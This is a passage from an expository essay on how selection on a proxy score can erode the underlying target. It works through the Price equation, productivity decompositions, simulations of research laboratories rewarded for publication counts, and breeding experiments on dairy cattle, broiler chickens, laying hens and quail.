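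*The problem with the price equation* (2020) raises a more technical objection about the slope, arguing that the equation is so general that its terms are meaningless unless one restricts how success may depend on the trait. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) demonstrates this with simulated parents, 2,500 at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1. Their expected number of offspring rose with the square of the trait, with no linear effect. The ordinary equation, which uses a straight line, still gave a linear coefficient of 0.984, while a version with a squared term gave coefficients close to the true ones. Both versions balanced exactly, but because both are identities, that is no reason to prefer either. Van Veelen would choose between them with ordinary statistical tests of which model fits the data.

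Gardner answers that the equation doesn't require a straight-line relation. However badly the line fits, its slope times the variance gives the correct change in the average due to selection. This is right, and van Veelen's own generalized equation has the same covariance whichever model one puts into it. His criticism therefore doesn't change the −0.1 calculated for the three laboratories, but it does apply to anyone who treats the fitted slope as a lasting fact about funding and uses it to predict what a different mixture of laboratories would do. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary, welcomes van Veelen's approach because its parameters describe real interactions better, but notes that the approach doesn't predict the outcome of selection either.

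### Choosing the unit

The size of each term also depends on what one counts as a unit. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) gives the example of a planner who studies how people travel. If each later train traveller counts as a descendant of earlier train travellers, a growing share of train travel is a change in frequencies, which is selection. If the same people instead count as descendants of their mothers, a son's taking the train when his mother drove is a change within a lineage.

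A change within a laboratory can likewise be selection among its procedures. Suppose a laboratory with rigour 0.6 uses two procedures equally often, a careful one with rigour 0.8 and a quick one with rigour 0.4. The head repeats whatever led to a publication last time, without asking why it worked, and after a year the quick procedure accounts for three quarters of the projects. The laboratory's rigour is now 0.5. This drop is within-unit change if the units are laboratories, but it is entirely selection if the units are procedures, because neither procedure has changed.

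The equation accommodates this by applying a second time. Let y be the rigour of a procedure and v its relative success inside the laboratory. Then for each laboratory

Δz = Cov(v, y) + E(vΔy)

and this expression can replace Δz in the original equation. In the example, v is 0.5 for the careful procedure and 1.5 for the quick one, so the covariance is −0.1 and the second part is zero. The procedures could in turn consist of smaller steps that people keep or drop. A claim that an institution failed "by selection" is therefore incomplete until it names the unit. Frank has also applied the equation to learning algorithms, in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025).

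When units belong to larger groups, the selection term itself splits into two levels. With W and Z for a group's average success and average trait, and groups of equal size,

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average over groups of the covariance within each

Biologists use this multilevel form to study altruism, since groups with more altruists may do better even though altruists lose out to others within each group. The same could happen with rigour in research. Suppose one department has three careful researchers and one hasty one, and another has one careful researcher and three hasty ones. Funders favour the first department, so its members' average success is 1.2, compared with 0.8 in the second. But within each department, a hasty researcher's success is 0.4 higher than a careful colleague's. The between-department term is +0.05, which only partly offsets the within-department term of −0.075,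 so the share of careful researchers falls from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

The between-group term can be nonzero even when nobody chose between groups. If careful researchers have a success of 0.8 and hasty ones 1.2 wherever they work, the between-department term is −0.025 because the second department has more hasty people. Okasha and Otsuka treat this as a special case of a more general problem, that an association can have several causes.

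### Firms, wages and windshields

Economists make the same kind of split when they study how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from firms improving and how much from better firms replacing worse ones. In an invented example, firm A has 40 per cent of an industry's workers and produces 100 per worker, B has 40 per cent and produces 80, and C has 20 per cent and produces 50. The industry's average is 82 per worker. Some years later, C has closed. A now has 50 per cent of the workers and produces 104 per worker, B has 30 per cent and produces 85, and a new firm, D, has 20 per cent and produces 90. The average has risen by 13.5, to 95.5.

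| Source of the change | How to calculate it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within surviving firms | Old share × change in productivity | 3.6 |
| Reallocation among surviving firms | Change in share × gap between the firm's old productivity and 82 | 2.0 |
| Interaction | Change in share × change in productivity | −0.1 |
| Entry | New firm's share × gap between its productivity and 82 | 1.6 |
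| Exit | Closed firm's old share × its shortfall below 82 | 6.4 |

Only about a quarter of the growth comes from firms that became more productive at their old size. Reallocation and exit are forms of selection, and the interaction corresponds to the middle term in Okasha and Otsuka's version. Entry has no counterpart in the basic Price equation, where every later unit descends from an earlier one. For the same reason, an equation for a scientific field that takes in researchers from elsewhere would need a separate entry term.

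In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) finds the same algebra in other disciplines. Demographers use it to separate how much of the difference between two towns' death rates comes from their residents' ages and how much from different death rates among people of the same age. Economists use it to divide the wage gap between two groups into differences in education and differences in what each level of education pays. A pay gap that education doesn't explain may point to discrimination, so these economists often care most about the part that evolutionary biologists treat as a remainder. In Frank's account, the split becomes a causal claim only when someone specifies what would have stayed the same and what would have changed.

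Both selection and change within units raised output at the Safelite Glass Corporation, which installs car windows. During 1994 and 1995 its new managers moved workers from hourly wages to payment for each piece of work. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output rose by about 36 per cent, though his estimates ranged from 20 to 36 per cent depending on what he held constant. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more in response to the incentive. Part of the rest came from changes in who worked there, because the most productive workers left less often and the company could hire more productive people. Lazear's published version (2000) puts the rise in output per worker at 44 per cent, but the earlier paper's split does not apply to that figure.

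The piece rate could produce this selection without anyone picking the best workers. Safelite guaranteed roughly the old wage, so the job was no more attractive than before to the least able workers, but abler ones could now earn more by producing more. In Lazear's model, average ability rises if some workers stay on the guarantee and others produce enough to benefit from the piece rate.

Lazear split the change in Safelite's output, which was the score, so the case is not evidence of a Goodhart effect. If the company also wanted careful installation, a study would have to split the change in quality as well. Quality could have fallen because existing workers hurried, because hasty workers were more likely to stay, or both. Lazear mentions better quality as a possible advantage of hourly pay.

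Selection is easy to mistake for learning, as research by Shaw and Lazear at an autoglass company shows. Output was 53 per cent higher after a year on the job than at hiring. But workers who stayed longer also had higher output and learned faster early on, so comparing experienced workers with new ones would overstate how much a typical recruit learns. This is again the interaction between success and within-unit change, with staying in the job as the measure of success. As with the laboratory that closed, the records don't include the learning that the early leavers would have done.

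### The data needed to trace a Goodhart effect

To split a suspected decline in research quality in this way, an investigator would need:

- a measure of the target for every unit at the start, including those that later disappear;
- the same measure for the later population;
- a record of which units survived, how much they grew and which new units descended from them;
- the scores that the chooser actually used, and the origins of any newcomers.

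The measure of the target has to be independent of the score. If an investigator uses the score itself as the trait, the within-unit term includes the winners' regression to the mean on a second test, as if the winners had got worse. A noisy measure of the target creates the same problem if its errors also affected who was chosen.

With enough units, the investigator can also estimate how much of the selection term is associated with the score. This is done by replacing each unit's success with the average success of all units that had the same score, then taking the covariance of that average with the target. The rest of the selection term comes from luck or from other things the chooser noticed. If a decline in rigour is mostly in this remainder, publication counts are an unlikely explanation. Even a large score-related part would not prove that publication counts caused the decline, because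 the score might track something else the chooser valued, such as a famous supervisor.

Separating gaming from other within-unit change requires different evidence. If laboratories began splitting their papers soon after their funder announced that it would count papers, and similar laboratories under another funder did not, the count probably caused the change. To show that this was gaming, one would also need evidence that the laboratories split papers to raise their counts and that splitting did nothing for the target.

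Descent is likely to be the hardest item to record. Nettle points out that the equation requires influence to run one way, from identifiable ancestors to identifiable descendants, while people who exchange ideas influence each other repeatedly. A student who learns statistics from one supervisor, laboratory technique from another and writing habits from hundreds of papers has no single parent laboratory. An investigator could divide the student among several parents, but the size of the selection term would then depend on the share assigned to each.

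## Simulations: laboratories that never cheat and still get worse

A computer model of a scientific field can keep records that real fields lack, including every laboratory's methods, output and descent. Smaldino and McElreath built one to check the logic of their argument about publication counts, and also reviewed statistical power in published studies. They reasoned that if the argument failed even in theory, it could not be the right explanation. None of their honest laboratories changes its methods while it exists, so under the Price equation, nearly all of any decline would count as selection.

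### The rules

The model has 100 laboratories, each with three traits. *Power*, W, is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis under test is true. It is broader than statistical power because it covers the whole process from design to interpretation. *Effort*, e, represents everything a laboratory does to avoid false positives and runs from 1 to 100. The third trait is the share of a laboratory's studies that repeat published work. Every laboratory starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75.

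Each time step goes as follows.

1. Each laboratory starts a study with probability h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Rigorous work takes longer, so a laboratory with an effort of 75 starts 0.625 studies per step, and one with an effort of 1 starts a study at every step.
2. The laboratory picks a hypothesis. A new hypothesis is true with probability b = 0.1.
3. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W. A false one gives a positive result with probability α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e), the false-positive rate.
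4. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. They publish all replications.
5. The program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest.
6. It draws another ten, and the one with the highest total pay-off founds a new laboratory.
7. The new laboratory copies its parent's traits. Each trait has a 1 per cent chance of mutating by a small random amount, typically about one point in the case of effort.

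A laboratory can reach perfect power by accepting every hypothesis, but then it accepts all the false ones too. In the formula for α, the false positive rate therefore rises with power and falls with effort, if the other is held fixed.

Each new finding earns a pay-off of 1, so when nobody replicates anything, a laboratory's pay-off equals its number of publications. The pay-off doesn't include citations or journal prestige, though Smaldino and McElreath expect that adding prestige would also select for surprising results, which are more likely to be false. Output affects only which laboratories train the next generation, since which ones close depends on age.

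### What a laboratory gains by taking less care

The chance that a study of a new hypothesis produces a paper is bW + (1 − b)α. At an effort of 75, α is 0.8/16, or 0.05, so one study in eight comes out positive: 0.08 from true hypotheses and 0.045 from false ones. With 0.625 studies per step, the laboratory publishes about 0.08 papers per step, and 36 per cent of them are false. The same calculation for lower efforts, with power still at 0.8, gives:

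| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false | True findings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.050 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.061 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 88% | 0.080 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. Working faster multiplies its output by 1.6, which explains only a small part of the advantage. The rest arises because journals don't print negative results, and a study done with minimum effort is 5.4 times as likely to come out positive. Either factor alone would reward carelessness, so Smaldino and McElreath expect their conclusion to hold if at least one is present, whether negative results are harder to publish or less effort means more output.

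Labs in a field with better hypotheses have a weaker incentive to cut effort, but they still have one. If half of new hypotheses are true, cutting effort from 75 to 1 multiplies output by 2.8 and raises the share of false papers from 6 to 45 per cent.

### What happened in the runs

In the first runs, Smaldino and McElreath switched replication off, fixed effort at 75 and let power evolve. Within 100,000 steps, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1. Every study confirmed its hypothesis, and since only one hypothesis in ten was true, nine papers in ten were false. Smaldino and McElreath consider this case unrealistic because no laboratory could get away with confirming everything.

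They then fixed power at 0.8, as an institution might do by requiring large samples, and let effort evolve. Effort collapsed and false positives multiplied, because nobody checked effort and the laboratories that put in less of it spread.

The model can't be used to estimate how fast this would happen in a real field. A laboratory lasts about 100 steps, so a run of a million steps covers about 10,000 lifetimes, or 300,000 years if each lifetime is a 30-year career. Most of that time is spent waiting for mutations, which are rare and small, and lowering effort from 75 to 74 yields only 0.6 per cent more papers. Selection works much faster when careless laboratories already exist. If half the laboratories had an effort of 1, almost every sample of ten would include at least one of them, and careless methods would take over within a few lifetimes. They would spread even faster if laboratories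 imitated successful rivals.

### Why replication only slows the decline

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications, though more slowly. This happened even though the conditions were very favourable to replication. False findings are the most likely to fail replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed lost 100, the value of 100 papers. One whose finding held up gained a further 0.1. Replications were always published and earned half as much as new findings.

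To find out why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half the laboratories had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest pay-offs went to careless laboratories that nobody had caught.

If the best of ten laboratories founds the next one, careless methods can spread even though the average careless laboratory does much worse. An invented example shows how. Over 110 steps, a careful laboratory can expect to publish about 9 papers and a careless one about 22. Suppose that each paper earns one point, and that a failed replication takes 100 points from 5 per cent of the careful laboratories and 40 per cent of the careless ones. The careful laboratories then average 4 points and the careless ones −18. If half of all laboratories are careless, 30 per cent of the total are careless ones that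 avoided the penalty. A random sample of ten contains at least one of these 97 per cent of the time, and its score of about 22 will usually be the highest in the sample.

This result depends on the rule that only the top laboratory in a sample founds a new one. If the number of new laboratories depended on average pay-offs, the penalty in the example would protect careful work. Smaldino and McElreath defend their rule by arguing that scientific careers disproportionately reward the top tier, a claim about real science that the model cannot test.

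Replication also becomes less reliable as the field's methods get worse, because replicators use the same methods as everyone else. A laboratory with an effort of 75 fails to replicate a false finding 95 per cent of the time, while one with an effort of 1 does so only a third of the time. Both also fail to replicate one true finding in five. So when effort is low and replication is most needed, a failed replication is only weak evidence that the original finding was false.

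### An independent replication and a coding error

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild the model from its written description. The programmer worked in a different language and did not look at the original code until the new version was running. Smaldino and McElreath joined the project only later. Four of the five sets of results had the same shape as the originals, and in two of them the final values agreed to within 1 per cent.

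The exception was the set of runs in which laboratories could inherit different replication rates. In the original runs, the average rate had risen from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The 2016 paper plausibly attributed this to weak selection, since replications were always published. But because of a mistake in the program, every laboratory replicated 1 per cent of the time, whatever rate it inherited. The inherited rate therefore had no effect on success, and selection could not act on it. The average rose only through drift, because the program cut short mutations that would have taken a rate below zero and left upward mutations alone.

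With the mistake corrected, replications rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 steps, then declined. A replication earns 0.5 whatever its result, while a study of a new hypothesis at an effort of 75 earns 0.125 on average. The replications did not improve rigour, because a laboratory that can publish a replication whatever the outcome gains only by working faster. Kohrt and colleagues point out that effort fell at first because selection favoured quick replications. The original paper had implied that it fell in spite of them.

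As effort fell, studies of new hypotheses came out positive more often. Penalties aside, such studies bring more reward than replications once effort drops below about 3.6. Replication then declined, and the false-positive rate ended at 0.67, as before. The original conclusion therefore held, although the simulation reached it in a different way. The mistake did not affect the runs with the replication rate fixed at a quarter or a half, because in those runs the inherited rate and the starting rate were the same.

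### When choosing a good hypothesis takes work

In the original model, effort improves only the testing of a hypothesis, which a laboratory picks blindly. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let effort improve the choice as well. A laboratory that reads widely or works out a theory can discard unlikely ideas before testing them. The chance that its hypothesis is true becomes

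(b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e

which rises from b₀ at an effort of 1 towards b₁ at very high effort.

They also fixed what they call a "pathology" in the older formula, which gives a laboratory with a power of 1 a false-positive rate of 1 regardless of effort. In their version, such a laboratory has a false-positive rate of 1 only at minimum effort, and with great effort the rate approaches a floor set by the field's techniques.

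Stewart and Plotkin compared three fields, none of which did any replication. Effort collapsed in the two fields where the share of true hypotheses was fixed, at 1 per cent in one and 25 per cent in the other. In the third, laboratories could raise their share from 1 towards 25 per cent by working harder. Effort there rose and stayed high, and false positives stayed close to the technical minimum. The third field therefore ended up with better science than the one that got equally good hypotheses regardless of effort. Where the share was fixed, a laboratory lost nothing by reducing its effort. In the third field, a laboratory that did so tested more false hypotheses, still rejected most of them, and had fewer positive results to publish.

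The protection works only against small cuts. Take a field with a power of 1, a lowest possible false-positive rate of 0.04, the original model's cost in speed, and no loss of true positives from extra effort. Their equations then give the following output:

| Effort | Chance that the hypothesis is true | Papers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 0.210 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.199 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.186 |
| 1 | 1% | 1.000 |

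A laboratory that cuts its effort from 7 to 3 publishes less, so its methods don't spread. But one that drops straight to 1 accepts every hypothesis it tests and publishes almost five times as much as its careful rivals. Stewart and Plotkin consider only small departures from the norm in their mathematical analysis, and effort changes by one point at a time in their simulations, so careful fields in their model rarely meet such a competitor. A real field might, if a newcomer brings a full set of careless habits from elsewhere, though referees would probably notice a laboratory that never had a negative result. Stewart and Plotkin warn that low-effort science is likely to be stable in every field, whatever its theory.

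Replication had mixed effects in their model. Without theory, it failed to keep effort high, as it had in Smaldino and McElreath's model. In one field where theory alone was not enough, making 10 per cent of studies replications kept effort high. But very high replication rates could lower effort again in a careful field, because a laboratory that only repeats other people's studies has no use for theory and so gains nothing from effort. The same problem appeared when replication took over in the corrected version of the older model.

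### Lotteries, negative results and better referees

Universities are slow to change how they hire, so in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked whether funders and journals could stop the decline while universities kept counting papers. Their simulated laboratories pay for each study out of grants. The laboratories inherit the false-positive rate itself, which starts at 0.05, and rigour no longer takes extra time.

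Funding the applicant with the most publications produced the same runaway decline as before. Funding applicants by lottery slowed the decline but led to the same result. A lottery is neutral between careful and careless laboratories, but the most productive laboratories still supplied the next generation. Funding the most rigorous applicant worked very well when grants were small. When grants were large, even this could eventually fail, because a laboratory that won one early could live on it for a long time and prosper by publishing as much as possible.

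Journals could help by printing negative results, but only if they printed nearly all of them. In this model, 12.5 per cent of studies give a positive result at a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 0.05, and 98 per cent do at a laboratory with a rate of 1. If journals accept half of all negative results, the first laboratory publishes 56 per cent of its studies and the second 99 per cent. Even if they accept nine in ten, the second publishes 9 per cent more than the first.

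Better refereeing had a similar limit. If referees block nine in ten mistaken results and journals print no negative ones, the careless laboratory still publishes twice as many papers per study as the careful one. Smaldino and colleagues found that such reforms often improved the published literature much more than they improved the laboratories. Referees were removing errors while selection still favored the laboratories that made them, so the literature would quickly deteriorate if refereeing became less strict.

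The most practical remedy was a lottery with an entry requirement. Excluding only the laboratories with false-positive rates of 30 per cent or more cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent in many cases, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous applicants and awarding the rest by lottery also helped considerably.

These remedies work partly because the simulated funder can see each laboratory's false-positive rate, which is close to the target itself. A real funder would need another proxy, such as whether applicants register their plans in advance or share their data. Smaldino and colleagues recognize that rigour is hard to judge, and warn that rewarding the appearance of open science without the substance would recreate the original problem. The entry requirement is easier to defend than a prize for the most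 rigorous laboratories, because the funder only has to recognize the worst ones.

They also tried a weaker form of selection, in which a laboratory's chance of founding a new laboratory was proportional to its publications. The decline was slightly less dramatic but otherwise similar. But this model has no penalty for failed replications, so the test doesn't show whether such penalties would work if the top laboratories had less of an advantage.

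### Researchers who care about the goal

The models so far leave out any wish to do good science. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds people who value the goal and decide how hard to work for it. Its model covers any competition that uses a score, including those in science, schools and markets.

Braganza represents each person's practice as a direction between two axes, one for the score and one for the goal. The smaller the angle between the axes, the better the score is as a proxy. If the axes are 45 degrees apart, a unit of effort aimed purely at the score produces a score of 1 and a goal value of 0.71, while a unit aimed halfway between them produces 0.92 of each. If they are 90 degrees apart, effort aimed purely at the score adds nothing to the goal value, and at wider angles it lowers the goal value.

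People choose their effort by weighing the satisfaction of serving the goal, the wish to stay above a survival threshold, and the burden of the work. A newcomer may replace anyone below the threshold, and inherits the practice of someone above it with a small random change. Talent also affects how hard people find the work, but newcomers receive it at random.

When people care only about surviving, selection pushes practices towards pure score-seeking. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) ran an earlier version of the model for longer and found that this shift stops partway when people also care about the goal. With fiercer competition, the population reached that point sooner, but the point itself hardly changed.

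The equations suggest why. People whose practices serve the goal get more satisfaction from each unit of effort, so they work harder, which also raises their scores. If satisfaction were the only motive, people whose practices lie exactly halfway between the axes would score highest. But the wish to survive motivates everyone, including pure score-seekers, so the highest-scoring practices lie closer to the score axis.

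Braganza let agents choose their practices as well as their effort. When they cared enough about the goal, the population settled about twice as far from pure score-seeking as it did when practices were only inherited. The agents used their freedom to resist some of the selection pressure, the opposite of what one would expect from gaming. How reassuring this is depends on how strongly real researchers care about the goal compared with their careers, which the model treats as a free parameter.

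### Whether the count was ever a good measure

A sceptic could object that Smaldino and McElreath built their result into the equations. In their model, publications rise whenever effort falls, so the count was never a good guide to rigour and cannot have stopped being one. The laboratories all start out identical and differ in output only by luck. Once effort varies, the laboratories with more papers are on average less careful.

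The objection is correct as far as rigour goes. It still applies to the 2019 model, which drops the assumption that rigour slows work, because the preference for positive results still rewards carelessness. If journals printed everything and rigour took no extra time, every laboratory would publish equally often and rigour would not decline. This agrees with the earlier proof that decline requires a trade-off. The simulations show that honesty does not prevent decline once careless work produces more papers, but they are not evidence that careless work produces more papers in any real field.

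The count is a better guide to the number of true findings. A laboratory at the minimum effort of 1 makes 0.08 true findings per step, compared with 0.05 at an effort of 75, so selection for publications increases the number of true findings. But readers would have to check an average of 8.5 papers to find a true one at an effort of 1, compared with 1.6 at an effort of 75.

With a small addition to the model, the number of papers is a good measure at first and later fails. Suppose that half of all new laboratories, chosen at random, have an able head who can run twice as many studies, and that students inherit methods but not ability, as in Braganza's model. While everyone works at an effort of 75, able heads publish 0.16 papers and make 0.10 true findings per step, and the others produce half as many of each. At this stage, a committee that counts papers picks the laboratories that discover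 most, without reducing reliability.

Then one of the less able heads starts working at an effort of 1 and publishes 0.68 papers per step. The committee now prefers this laboratory to the able and careful ones, although it makes 0.08 true findings per step to their 0.10 and publishes 7.5 false findings for every true one. Once its methods have spread to every laboratory, the most able heads again have the highest paper counts, but 88 per cent of the field's papers are false.

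## Breeding experiments: selecting animals that cannot know the score

Selective breeding applies the same process as those simulations to real populations. A breeder records a score for each animal, such as its milk yield or egg count, and breeds from the highest scorers. The animals cannot game the score because they do not know it exists. Breeders also know each animal's ancestry and can estimate how strongly offspring take after their parents.

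Farms changed their feed, housing and medicine while the breeding went on, so those changes could also explain differences in the animals. The best studies therefore keep a second, unselected line of animals under the same conditions. If only the selected line changes, the shared conditions cannot be the reason.

### How selection for one trait moves another

An animal that scores highly passes on its other genes along with those that raised its score. If some of the genes behind the score also affect a second trait, or sit close on a chromosome to genes that do, the second trait will change too. Geneticists call this a *correlated response*. When breeders choose both parents by their own scores, the expected change per generation is

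correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

- i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the parents' average score exceeds the population's.
- h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of the score and the second trait. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic effects which parents pass on.
- r is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the genetic effects on the two traits go together.
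- σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait.

For Israeli dairy cattle, Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, give heritabilities of 0.4 for protein yield and 0.05 for conception, with a genetic correlation of −0.38. If breeders keep the top 10 per cent by protein yield, i is 1.755. Protein yield then rises by 0.70 standard deviations per generation, and conception falls by 1.755 × 0.632 × 0.224 × 0.38, or 0.094 standard deviations. If four inseminations in ten succeed, that is a loss of about 4.6 percentage points. (Real programmes are more complicated, since bulls give no milk and breeders have to judge them by their relatives.)

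The genetic correlation can change under selection. Weller and colleagues expect it to become more negative when breeders select for several traits at once, because gene variants that improve two traits together spread first, and the remaining variation comes increasingly from variants that help one trait and harm the other. A trade-off need not exist at first, though. In the simulated cattle of *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* (2026), 50 generations of selection for milk alone raised fertility slightly, but fertility fell steeply when selection was limited to variants that helped milk and harmed fertility.

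### Milk and fertility

The best evidence on real cattle comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept one line of Holstein cows unselected since 1964 alongside another selected for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 1964 and 2004 the annual yield of American Holsteins rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while the time they needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Minnesota's selected line followed both trends, while yield and time to conceive stayed the same in the unselected line, which was managed the same way. Nobody had selected either line for fertility, so the lack of such selection does not alone explain why fertility fell in the line selected for milk.

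Ma and colleagues also compared the two lines' DNA. Selection had affected about 40 per cent of the genome, and they found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the affected regions. Some fertility genes would turn up by chance with so much of the genome affected. It is more telling that, in the regions with these genes, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower the pregnancy rate, and did so more consistently than in the genome as a whole.

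The size of the trade-off is still in dispute. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found correlations between milk and fertility close to zero in its own sample, and cites earlier work in which the highest-yielding herds were also the more fertile. Good management could explain the herd comparison, since feeding cows well increases both milk and pregnancies, even if the genes that raise one lower the other. But management does not explain the near-zero genetic correlation, which suggests that the trade-off is weaker in some populations than in others.

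Breeders had expected better management to make up for any loss of fertility, but according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, it did not. Whether this counts as a Goodhart effect depends on the target. Breeders got more milk, but if they wanted profitable cows, yield left out the cost of failed inseminations and vets' bills. Even so, VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, credits selection with making cows more profitable, so the target apparently improved overall even though fertility, a valuable part of it, declined.

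### Growth and walking in broiler chickens

The evidence on broilers, chickens raised for meat, is weaker. Their growth rate rose from 25 to 100 grams a day in about 50 years, and *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites an estimate that genetics accounts for 85 to 90 per cent of such gains. The skeleton still takes 23 to 27 weeks to mature, so a bird that reaches market weight within weeks has immature legs. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) assessed 51,000 birds at an average age of 40 days and found that 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk.

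That survey had no unselected flock for comparison, and its figures depend heavily on the birds' age. *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers* describes an experiment in which the share of birds with an impaired gait rose from 8.8 per cent in week 6 to 85 per cent in week 9. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, a 2026 review, cautions against treating selection for growth as the sole direct cause, partly because breeding also changed the birds' proportions and breast muscle. But those changes also came from selection, so this objection does little to show that breeding wasn't responsible. Feed, housing and infection are better alternative explanations, and they make it hard to say how much of the lameness is genetic. In the commercial trial reported in University of Bristol's *Slower growing chickens experience higher welfare, commercial scale study finds*, the slower-growing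 breeds were much healthier, which supports a role for breeding.

### Hens that lay well alone

Egg producers usually keep several hens to a cage, where a breeder can't tell which hen laid which egg. Some breeding companies therefore tested their candidates in single cages. They scored each hen on her output when alone, but the target was her output in a shared cage.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir caged hens with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and selected or rejected each family as a whole on its joint record. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, which alone would have raised the total to about 181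 eggs at the old rate of laying.

The unselected hens in that experiment lived in single cages, so these figures could partly reflect changes in conditions over the years. A later comparison put three lines side by side, and Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, summarize the results:

| Line | Basis of selection | Eggs per hen in single cages | Eggs per hen in 12-hen cages | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-hen cages |
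|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Output in single cages | Most | Fewer than the group-selected line | 89% |
| Group-selected | Output and survival of the whole cage | Middle | Most | 20% |
| Unselected | None | Fewest | Fewer than the group-selected line | 54% |

The commercial line descended from the same stock as the unselected one, after many more years of selection for output in single cages. It had the best breeder's score of the three lines, but when housed in groups, its hens died far more often than the unselected ones. Farmers wanted their hens to survive, and survival fell without any hen having a strategy to lower it. The 89 per cent death rate is not typical of farms, because Muir and colleagues left the beaks intact and the lights on full, while commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights to prevent pecking. The company's breeding was also not a controlled experiment,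 so other differences between the lines may have contributed to the deaths.

Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion paper on behavior, found no differences among the young adults of the three lines when each hen lived alone. In 12-hen cages, the commercial hens were the most aggressive and the group-selected hens the least. A breeder who watched the candidates only in single cages would have had no warning of this aggression. But group-selected males were more aggressive than unselected males in contests between pairs, so selection had not reduced aggression in every setting.

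Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for 'Goodness'?*, doubts that the group-selected hens learned to cooperate at all. He suggests that choosing the best cages favoured passive hens, which live on what a few dominant birds leave behind. The aggressive males don't fit this explanation very well, but hens may differ from males. Whether the hens became cooperative or passive, changing the unit of selection changed which hens had offspring.

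### Why harming a neighbour can raise the score

A more famous version of the experiment appears in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), where Muir breeds from the best layer in each nine-hen cage until six hens in a cage are dead and the other three have plucked one another nearly bare. The published comparison did not include a line bred this way, because the company had tested each hen in a cage by herself. With no neighbour to harm, a hen could not owe her high output to bullying. The likelier explanation is a correlated response, in which some genes that raise laying also raise aggression.

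The famous version does describe something that can happen when breeders select individual hens from shared cages. Suppose a hen's genes make her lay 20 more eggs than average, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 4 fewer because she drives them from the food. She has the highest count in the cage, so the breeder chooses her. Once every hen carries these genes, each gains 20 eggs but loses 32 to her eight cage-mates, so she lays 12 fewer than the original average.

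Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the general condition. With n unrelated animals in a group, choosing the best individuals lowers the population's average if

V + (n − 1)C < 0

where V is the variance of the animals' genetic effects on their own score, and C is the covariance between those effects and their effects on each neighbour's score. In a nine-hen cage, the average falls if each extra egg that a hen's genes give her costs every neighbour more than an eighth of an egg. Such a small cost would be hard to notice in any one neighbour.

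This case complicates the use of the Price equation. If the trait is the number of eggs, the selection term is positive because the best layers have the most daughters. The within-unit term is negative because those daughters lay fewer eggs among more aggressive companions. It would be a mistake to read that loss as evidence of gaming or poor care, since selection made the companions aggressive.

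Experiments with Japanese quail fit the theory. Ellen and colleagues describe one in which Muir selected for body weight at 43 days among birds in groups of 16. When he ignored the birds' effects on one another, mortality rose and weight fell slightly, though the drop in weight could have been chance. When he included those effects, weight increased and mortality fell a little.

The trade-off doesn't exist in every population. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, so selection against bite wounds also reduces biting. In crossbred hens, the kind that many egg farms use, genes that help a bird survive tend to shorten her cage-mates' lives, but purebred hens show no clear relation. Ellen and colleagues calculate that one generation of strong selection for individual survival among unrelated hens would lengthen the average life by 9.7 days in the purebreds and shorten it by 8.1 days in the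 crossbreds.

### Larger units and broader scores

Breeders can keep selecting individual hens if cage-mates are close relatives. A hen with genes for aggression then probably lives with others that have them too, and their aggression lowers her own record. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports a second quail experiment, in which the same selection for weight produced ten times as much gain in family groups as in random ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family groups and 8.5 per cent in the random groups.

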